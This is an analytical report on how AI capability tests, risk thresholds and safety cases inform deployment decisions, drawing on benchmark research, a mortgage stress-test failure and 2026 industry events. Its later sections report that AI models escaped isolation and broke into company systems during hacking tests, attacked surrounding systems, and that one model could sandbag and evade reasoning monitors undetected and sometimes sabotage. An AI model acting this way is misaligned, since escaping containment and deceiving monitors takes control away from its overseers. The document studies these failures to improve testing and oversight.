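A capability test can also underestimate a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. Testers may give it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or stop after too few attempts, as in the previous section's example.

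The experiments by Jones and colleagues show the same problem with safeguards. Many requests that models almost always refused still had a small chance of producing a harmful answer, and a test with one answer per request would usually miss it. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but if the model doesn't do it, it may still do so under other conditions.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

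A test that the best models nearly always pass puts only a lower limit on their ability. METR measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because nearly all of METR's tasks were too easy by then.

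METR had already added harder tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the total rose from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis can affect the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%.

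Longer tasks are expensive because people have to attempt them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

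Tasks that are too hard can also make models look weaker than they are. An ability may seem to appear suddenly when a model first succeeds, even if models had been improving steadily at the steps involved.

The difficulty scale also needs checking. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

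*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examines errors in the human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. A developer can therefore use the measure to judge how quickly AI is improving, but it is less reliable for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, such as 20 hours.

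### From test scores to real work

Automatic scoring favours tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested tasks that call for judgment, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A test that includes only tasks with clear answers would tend to exaggerate how well models do other kinds of work.

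*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because employees do not give AI a random sample of tasks and Naam converted scores from one measure to another. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat the benchmark estimates as forecasts of ordinary office work.

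The fact that a program can score benchmark tasks is a weaker reason to discount tests of cyberattacks than tests of research work, because an attacker trying to control a network can also easily tell whether the attack has worked. A test might therefore exaggerate a model's usefulness to a research team but still fairly measure its usefulness to a criminal.

### How a stress test passed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

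Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies created to support home lending, owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages in 2008. From 2002, their regulator used a stress test to calculate how much capital they needed to survive ten bad years. Some prominent economists thought that a company meeting this standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in each of the 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion in public money.

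Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. The regulator had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. To separate the model's errors from those in the scenario, Frame and colleagues gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. It still predicted that only about 0.5% of mortgages would default over two years, but the actual rate reached 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

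One reason was that borrowers' behaviour had changed. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors during the housing crash. Frame and colleagues also added variables such as credit scores, local unemployment and county house prices.

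They then ran the regulator's original scenario through each version of the model. For comparison, a separate legal minimum required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed.

| Model | Estimated loss when the government took over, as a share of loans | When the estimated loss passed 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Updated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
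| Updated, with more variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% from their peak in the scenario but by almost 18% in reality. The scenario also had prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default. With actual house prices, the best model's estimated loss would have exceeded the legal minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

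Nobody could have known in 2006 that prices would follow that path. Frame and colleagues accept that a scenario can be reasonable even if events turn out worse, because protecting a company against every possible crash might cost more than it is worth. They are more critical of the scenario's initial rise in prices, which made the test easy in the years that mattered most.

The test also left out loans the companies had not yet made. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 had been made in 2006 and 2007, so even an improved test in 2005 would have missed them. Including future loans would have required guessing how many the companies would make and how risky they would be. An AI developer leaves a similar gap if it tests a system with its first customers and tools, then adds riskier ones after release.

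The test was highly repeatable, because the law required the regulator to publish enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. But the regulator did this by putting every equation into a formal rule, so any significant change would have needed another round of rule-making. The regulator also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and the two companies had powerful allies there. The companies could plan around a fixed test and take risks that it did not measure. AI developers could do the same with a public benchmark that never changes.

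### Checking a risk model in parts

Frame and colleagues could check a mortgage model because people default every year. Jackson and colleagues propose checks for AI catastrophe models that do not require a catastrophe to have happened.

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and measures how much the result changes. If the number of attackers could double without changing the decision, analysts do not need a precise figure. If a small change reverses the decision, they should look for better evidence about that input. The analysis shows which errors would change the decision, but not whether the analysts have made them.

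Analysts can also check whether the same inputs stay important when the estimates change. Shapley values measure each input's average contribution to a result over all the orders in which the inputs could change. In the earlier ransomware example, on a logarithmic scale, the probability of success contributed 41% of the increase, the number of attackers and attempts 24% each, and damage 11%. Suppose a second panel expected AI to multiply these factors by 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3, respectively. The shares would then be 35%, 28%, 20% and 16%. Success would still contribute most and damage least. This agreement would help analysts choose defences, though both panels could have made the same mistake.

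Experiments can test individual parts of the model. In the ransomware example, attackers with AI have a 60% chance of getting into a network. Suppose 200 volunteers with similar skills try this in a realistic simulation and only 90 (45%) succeed. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the 60% is probably too high for people like these volunteers. Using 45% instead would lower the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 12% to 9%, and the expected loss from $324 million to $243 million a year. Researchers should compare the prediction with the result before updating the model, because a model will fit data they have already used to adjust it.

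Jackson and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of every assumption in a risk model, with the evidence for it and how confident analysts are. New evidence would trigger an update, for example when a developer releases a much more capable model or criminals use a new kind of attack. This is better than updating only once a year, because AI can change greatly in a few months. The mortgage regulator could have used such a list to notice that its assumptions about borrowers no longer held.

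Workshop participants also favoured comparing several risk models. Two models might disagree about the yearly loss but agree that blocking deceptive emails would help more than improving backups. That agreement could be enough to choose a defence, though not to decide whether the total risk was acceptable. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models with better records, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophe models. Several models may also agree simply because they share an assumption.

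### Backtesting without a catastrophe

Backtesting compares a model's predictions with past events. It cannot determine the probability of a societal catastrophe, because a decade without one would be almost equally likely at the low and high ends of the analysts' range of estimates.

A model's predictions are easier to check for frequent events. The ransomware model predicts 12 successful attacks a year without AI. If good records showed 30, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If records showed six, the model might be wrong, or victims might have reported only half of the attacks. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons are difficult even when records exist, because reports of damage vary so much between sources.

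Analysts can also backtest the early steps towards a catastrophe. Suppose a model predicts that 100 attempts to tamper with shared software will lead to ten intrusions, one of which will spread to many firms. Analysts can use records of attempts and intrusions to check the predicted number of intrusions, but they cannot use them to check the final step from a widespread failure to a trillion-dollar loss.

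Testers could backtest the stress test by running it on older, widely used AI systems. If the systems that caused more real incidents per user did no worse on the test than the others, that would be evidence against it. A test that ranked the older systems correctly would have some predictive value, but it could still fail on a newer system that was better at recognising when it was being tested.

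## How do estimates and tests decide whether a system is deployed?

A test affects a release only if someone has decided what to do about each possible result. AI developers usually decide this with capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they promise to add particular safeguards. They could instead use a risk threshold, which limits the harm itself, such as a maximum yearly probability that a system causes 1,000 deaths. Or they could write a safety case, which uses evidence to argue in a structured way that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

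| Tool | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A reliable test and a level that triggers safeguards | The test misses the ability, or the level is too high |
| Risk threshold | An agreed limit and a credible estimate of risk | The estimate is badly wrong, or the developer nudges it under the limit |
| Safety case | A stated use, a safety objective, an argument, evidence and a capable reviewer | A false assumption goes unnoticed in a persuasive document |

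Capability thresholds are popular because developers can measure what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. But capability is only one of the factors that determine harm, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The computing power used in training is even easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of harm, so they would use it only to identify models that need closer examination.

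According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), capability thresholds also provide little information about who may obtain a dangerous ability. In the invented deployment, a capability threshold alone cannot distinguish open release from restricted access because both involve the same model, even though vetting customers cuts the probability of a catastrophe to a tenth.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

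Aviation shows how much testing a strict risk threshold can require. Under American guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show this by flying, because by the 3 ÷ n rule from the previous section, it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

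Engineers can instead calculate the overall failure rate from the known failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But a wiring fault that disabled all three once in a million hours would put the aircraft 1,000 times over the limit of one failure in a billion hours.

The aviation limit also specifies an event and a unit of exposure. Koessler and colleagues list what a regulator must settle before writing a similar limit for AI, including which harms count, over what period, and whether to count only the harm that the AI adds to a baseline. If that baseline includes rivals' future systems, each company could justify a reckless release by expecting the others to be reckless.

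A single limit on total risk prevents a developer from splitting a large risk into many small ones, which the probability cutoff discussed earlier would allow. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

Other industries do not agree on an acceptable level of risk. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. If the societal catastrophe in the invented deployment would kill at least that many people, restricted access would only just meet the loosest of these limits, and only on the most optimistic estimate. On the most pessimistic estimate, the probability of catastrophe would be 100 times that limit, even though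 the benefits of restricted access would still exceed its expected losses by $0.389 billion a year.

A limit copied from another industry could therefore forbid a release that passes a cost-benefit test. Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify a looser limit. They also describe a common compromise with two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. If the risk falls between the two limits, the company must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost "grossly disproportionate" amounts. This avoids a single cutoff, but people can disagree about what counts as disproportionate.

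### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Companies would then make the difficult risk estimate before any particular release is at stake, and would only have to test each new model against the capability thresholds.

For example, suppose the invented ransomware groups launch 200 attacks a year. Without AI, 6% succeed and each success costs $5 million, so the expected loss is $60 million a year. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI system may add no more than $100 million a year to that loss. If AI affects only the success rate, the system reaches the limit when that rate rises to 16%. If experts expect a 16% success rate when the groups use a system that solves 70% of a hacking benchmark, the developer can set its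 capability threshold at 70%, or somewhat lower to leave a margin.

But AI might also increase the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack. With the increases from the earlier example, these three factors alone would raise the expected loss to $162 million. The system would then exceed the limit even if it made no attack more likely to succeed, so the 70% threshold would be far too high.

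Because risk estimates can be this wrong, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, crossing one could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This approach also lets a company decide that the estimate is unreliable and carry on. Still, setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide after a bad result that the risk is acceptable.

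A firm limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. If an analyst lowered each of five probabilities by 20%, their product would fall by about two-thirds. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate each step, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. They also suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

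Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following a list of design rules made a plant or a railway safe, and safety cases then spread. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the developer must argue for a safety outcome, and that a reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds.

Their sketch for an AI system begins with the objective that the system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how much the model could improve with better tools. The scope defines when the argument expires, for instance after further training that uses more than 10% of the original computing power.

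For the invented deployment, a safety case for restricted access might claim that vetting keeps out 90% of malicious customers and therefore cuts the probability of a catastrophe by 90%. A good reviewer would ask who the remaining 10% are, because if they are the most skilled and account for half the danger, vetting only halves the probability. Testing the model would not reveal this mistake, because it is in the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

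Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. The developer must instead show that its safeguards will work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems. They also report criticism that safety cases create false assurance. There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though most people who work with them think they do. An independent reviewer with time and access to the system is probably more useful than a longer document.

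### What a test is worth

Testing helps a decision-maker only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the developer in the invented deployment thinks it equally likely that the yearly probability of a catastrophe under open release is 1 in 100,000 (the safe case) or 1 in 1,000 (the dangerous case). The average of the two is 0.000505. With the formulas from the section on decision rules, the net values per year are:

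Open release = 0.69 − 1,000 × 0.000505 = $0.185 billion

Restricted access = 0.489 − 100 × 0.000505 = $0.4385 billion

Withholding the system is worth nothing, so without a test the developer should restrict access.

Suppose a free and perfect test reveals which case is true. In the safe case, the developer releases openly and gains $0.68 billion. In the dangerous case, it restricts access and gains $0.389 billion. The average is $0.5345 billion, so the test adds $0.096 billion a year.

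A less reliable test may not change the decision. Suppose it never gives a false alarm but misses half of the dangerous systems. Out of 100 systems, 50 are dangerous and the test catches 25. Of the 75 that pass, 25 are still dangerous, so a clean result lowers the probability of danger only from one half to one third. Among systems that pass, the average yearly probability of a catastrophe is about 1 in 2,900, which is above the break-even point of 1 in 4,500. The developer should restrict access whatever the result, so it need not run the test.

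To find how good the test must be, let m be the share of dangerous cases that it misses. Acting on a clean result gains $0.192 billion a year if the system is safe and loses $0.699 billion if it is dangerous. The test's value is therefore

0.5 × 0.192 − 0.5 × m × 0.699 = 0.096 − 0.3495m

This is positive only if m is below about 0.27, so the test can affect the choice only if it catches more than about 73% of dangerous cases.

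| Share of dangerous cases caught | Best choice after a clean result | Value added per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Restricted access | $0 |
| 80% | Open release | $0.026bn |
| 90% | Open release | $0.061bn |
| 100% | Open release | $0.096bn |

False alarms also reduce a test's value, but by less than missed dangerous systems do, because restricting a safe system costs $0.192 billion a year while openly releasing a dangerous one costs $0.699 billion. A test that caught 90% of dangerous cases but gave a false alarm in 20% of safe ones would still add $0.042 billion.

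The same weak test can be useful to a developer who believes the chance of the dangerous case is only 10%. Without a test, that developer would release openly. A test that caught half of the dangerous cases would then add about $35 million a year, because each alarm would prevent a bad release. A test can therefore justify adding caution even when it is far too weak to justify removing it.

Real tests show that a model can break into a certain network, for example, or that it refused a certain share of requests. They do not give a probability of catastrophe, so someone must judge how much more often such a result would occur in the dangerous case than in the safe one. If a model might recognise the test and behave well, the share of dangerous cases the test catches is also uncertain. A developer that cannot show that this share exceeds 73% has no good reason to lift its restrictions after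 a clean result.

### Restricting access while testing

Testing takes time, and the developer has to do something with the system meanwhile. Suppose the perfect test takes three months.

| Plan | Net value in the first year |
|---|---|
| Release openly without testing | $0.185bn |
| Withhold for three months, then follow the test | $0.401bn |
| Restrict access all year without testing | $0.439bn |
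| Restrict access for three months, then follow the test | $0.511bn |

Restricting access during the test is better than full release because it avoids most of the risk while the developer knows least. It is better than delay because vetted customers still get $0.11 billion of net benefits in those three months, and their use gives the developer evidence that a laboratory cannot provide. The developer can also widen access later, but it may not be able to undo a wide release if someone copies the model or uses it to find software flaws that nobody can quickly fix.

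Restricted access is harder to justify if vetting works poorly. If vetting only halved the probabilities, restricted access would earn about $0.05 billion over the three months, and the developer would have to withhold the system if the test found danger. Delay is better when even vetted use has an expected net cost, or when it is too early to tell whether vetting works.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical,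 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For each risk, signatories to the Code define tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. They leave a safety margin and proceed only if the risk meets their own criteria. They also report on the model to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The Code combines capability thresholds with something close to a safety case, but the developer chooses how much risk is acceptable. The Act doesn't require approval before release, although the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

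California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and apply thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

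SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It sets no maximum probability for such an event. A developer could publish a lax threshold and comply with it, although the public could see that it was lax. The fines, up to $1 million per violation, are small for companies this large.

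Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development. Such a law would apply to Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, but also to its competitors.

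### What drove the decisions of 2026

Developers and the US government held back several leading models in 2026, for quite different reasons.

| When | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government order |
| Summer | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Incident |
| August | OpenAI stops work on Astra that lacks new security controls | Test |
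| September | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical and releases it with safeguards | Test |
| September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models again | Incident |
| November | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Forecast |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Precaution |

Anthropic suspended all access to its two most advanced models for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials decided that its capabilities resembled those that led to the Anthropic restrictions. Both interventions were therefore based on judgments about capability, but Fortune describes a process with few rules and little transparency. Officials have an advantage over developers because they lose no sales by restricting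 a model. But if the evidence for an order isn't public, other developers can't tell which capabilities would trigger the next one, and researchers can't check whether the order was justified.

In the summer, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It let each run resume once it met new controls.

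OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to the incident, early test results for Astra and rapid internal progress. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

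This incident is a reason for more testing, but it was also a failure of testing. Even a free test isn't worth running if it is too likely to cause a catastrophe itself. In the hypothetical deployment, a perfect test adds $96 million a year in value. If the test had more than about a 1 in 10,400 chance of setting off the trillion-dollar catastrophe, the expected loss would exceed a year of that value.

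On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. Acting on a danger that cannot be ruled out makes sense when missing a real danger would do more harm than a false alarm, as in the invented example.

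Later tests supported the suspicion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

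The rating allowed OpenAI to release the model if it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI chose something between open release and restricted access, at first letting only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. AISI's supporting result from Zero Energy came three months after the release.

Evidence that the safeguards were sufficient was more mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it could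 deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

These findings weaken any argument that treats good behaviour and monitoring as independent protections, because a model that attempts harm may also try to hide it. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a second time from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Published during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI's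 *Managing frontier AI risk* has since set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

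Unlike a test of the model, a forecast lets a company prepare before a dangerous model exists. But outsiders can't check a forecast by rerunning it, as they can with a hacking test. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help others speed up their work. The public therefore has to rely largely on METR's and Anthropic's judgment.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no specific incident or concern led to the decision. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects will continue, and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied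 with its progress by January. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards.

Anthropic's delay until January is hard to evaluate from outside unless the company states beforehand what would count as enough progress.

### Risks before release

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed events inside the company that a test before public release would have come too late to prevent. An unreleased model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to valuable systems, including those used to train its successors. Koessler and colleagues therefore apply thresholds to decisions about starting large training runs as well as to decisions about releases.

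OpenAI tested Astra's alignment before internal use and at first gave only some employees access. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. A fixed wait gives testers time but doesn't ensure they find anything, so it works best if the company also says which findings would extend it. Keeping a model internal is therefore not the same as the "withhold" option in the invented deployment, which was assumed to carry no risk.

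### Conflicts of interest and competition

A developer that makes its own deployment decisions may rationally ignore a test that would be valuable to society. Suppose the developer in the invented deployment receives a quarter of the benefits and can lose no more than its $20 billion of assets in a catastrophe. Ignoring smaller incidents, moving from restricted access to open release earns it $75 million more a year and, even in the dangerous case, raises its own expected loss by only $18 million. It would prefer open release whatever the test found, so even a perfect test is worth nothing to it. Society would lose $699 million a year from open release in the dangerous case, and a perfect test would be worth $96 million a year to society.

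Reputation, liability and conscience can change that calculation, and developers accepted costly delays in 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale and announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. But all these companies decided for themselves when their safeguards were good enough to resume. An outside evaluator who can delay a release would be a better check than one who only receives the results.

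Competition gives companies a stronger reason not to wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which everyone would be better off slowing down together, but each gains by continuing while the others wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom" but rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first.

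*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails tests for dangerous abilities, all developers pause related work until they reach agreed safety thresholds. Pausing together would remove much of the penalty for being the first to find a danger. It would also give each developer a reason to doubt its rivals' alarms, so developers would need to agree on the tests before any model failed one.

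In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha suggests a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments state what they would do if specified events occurred. They could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha cites experiments in which people stopped cooperating to prevent a disaster once they were unsure where the dangerous threshold was, even though they understood the stakes. Publishing the planned responses would at least remove each participant's uncertainty about what the others will do.

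### Limits that move

A company can also change a threshold once it becomes burdensome. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, and warns that false alarms create pressure to relax standards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar provision for when a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint prevents little harm if an equally dangerous system is already available. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful company can lead all the others to loosen their limits.

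Before Astra, OpenAI had also changed how its rules treat safeguards. The first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, required OpenAI to score each model again with its safeguards in place and allowed release only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version replaced this score with a judgment about whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A judgment may suit safeguards that no simple score can describe, but it makes it harder to tell when a limit has been broken.

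Some changes to capability thresholds are improvements, because a threshold set for 2024 models may be too high or too low for 2026 models. Koessler and colleagues' method offers a way to distinguish these from changes that allow more risk. If a developer had published the level of risk that each threshold was meant to enforce, it could raise the threshold after showing that better safeguards kept the estimated risk below that level. If it also had to raise the acceptable level of risk, everyone could see that it had loosened the limit.
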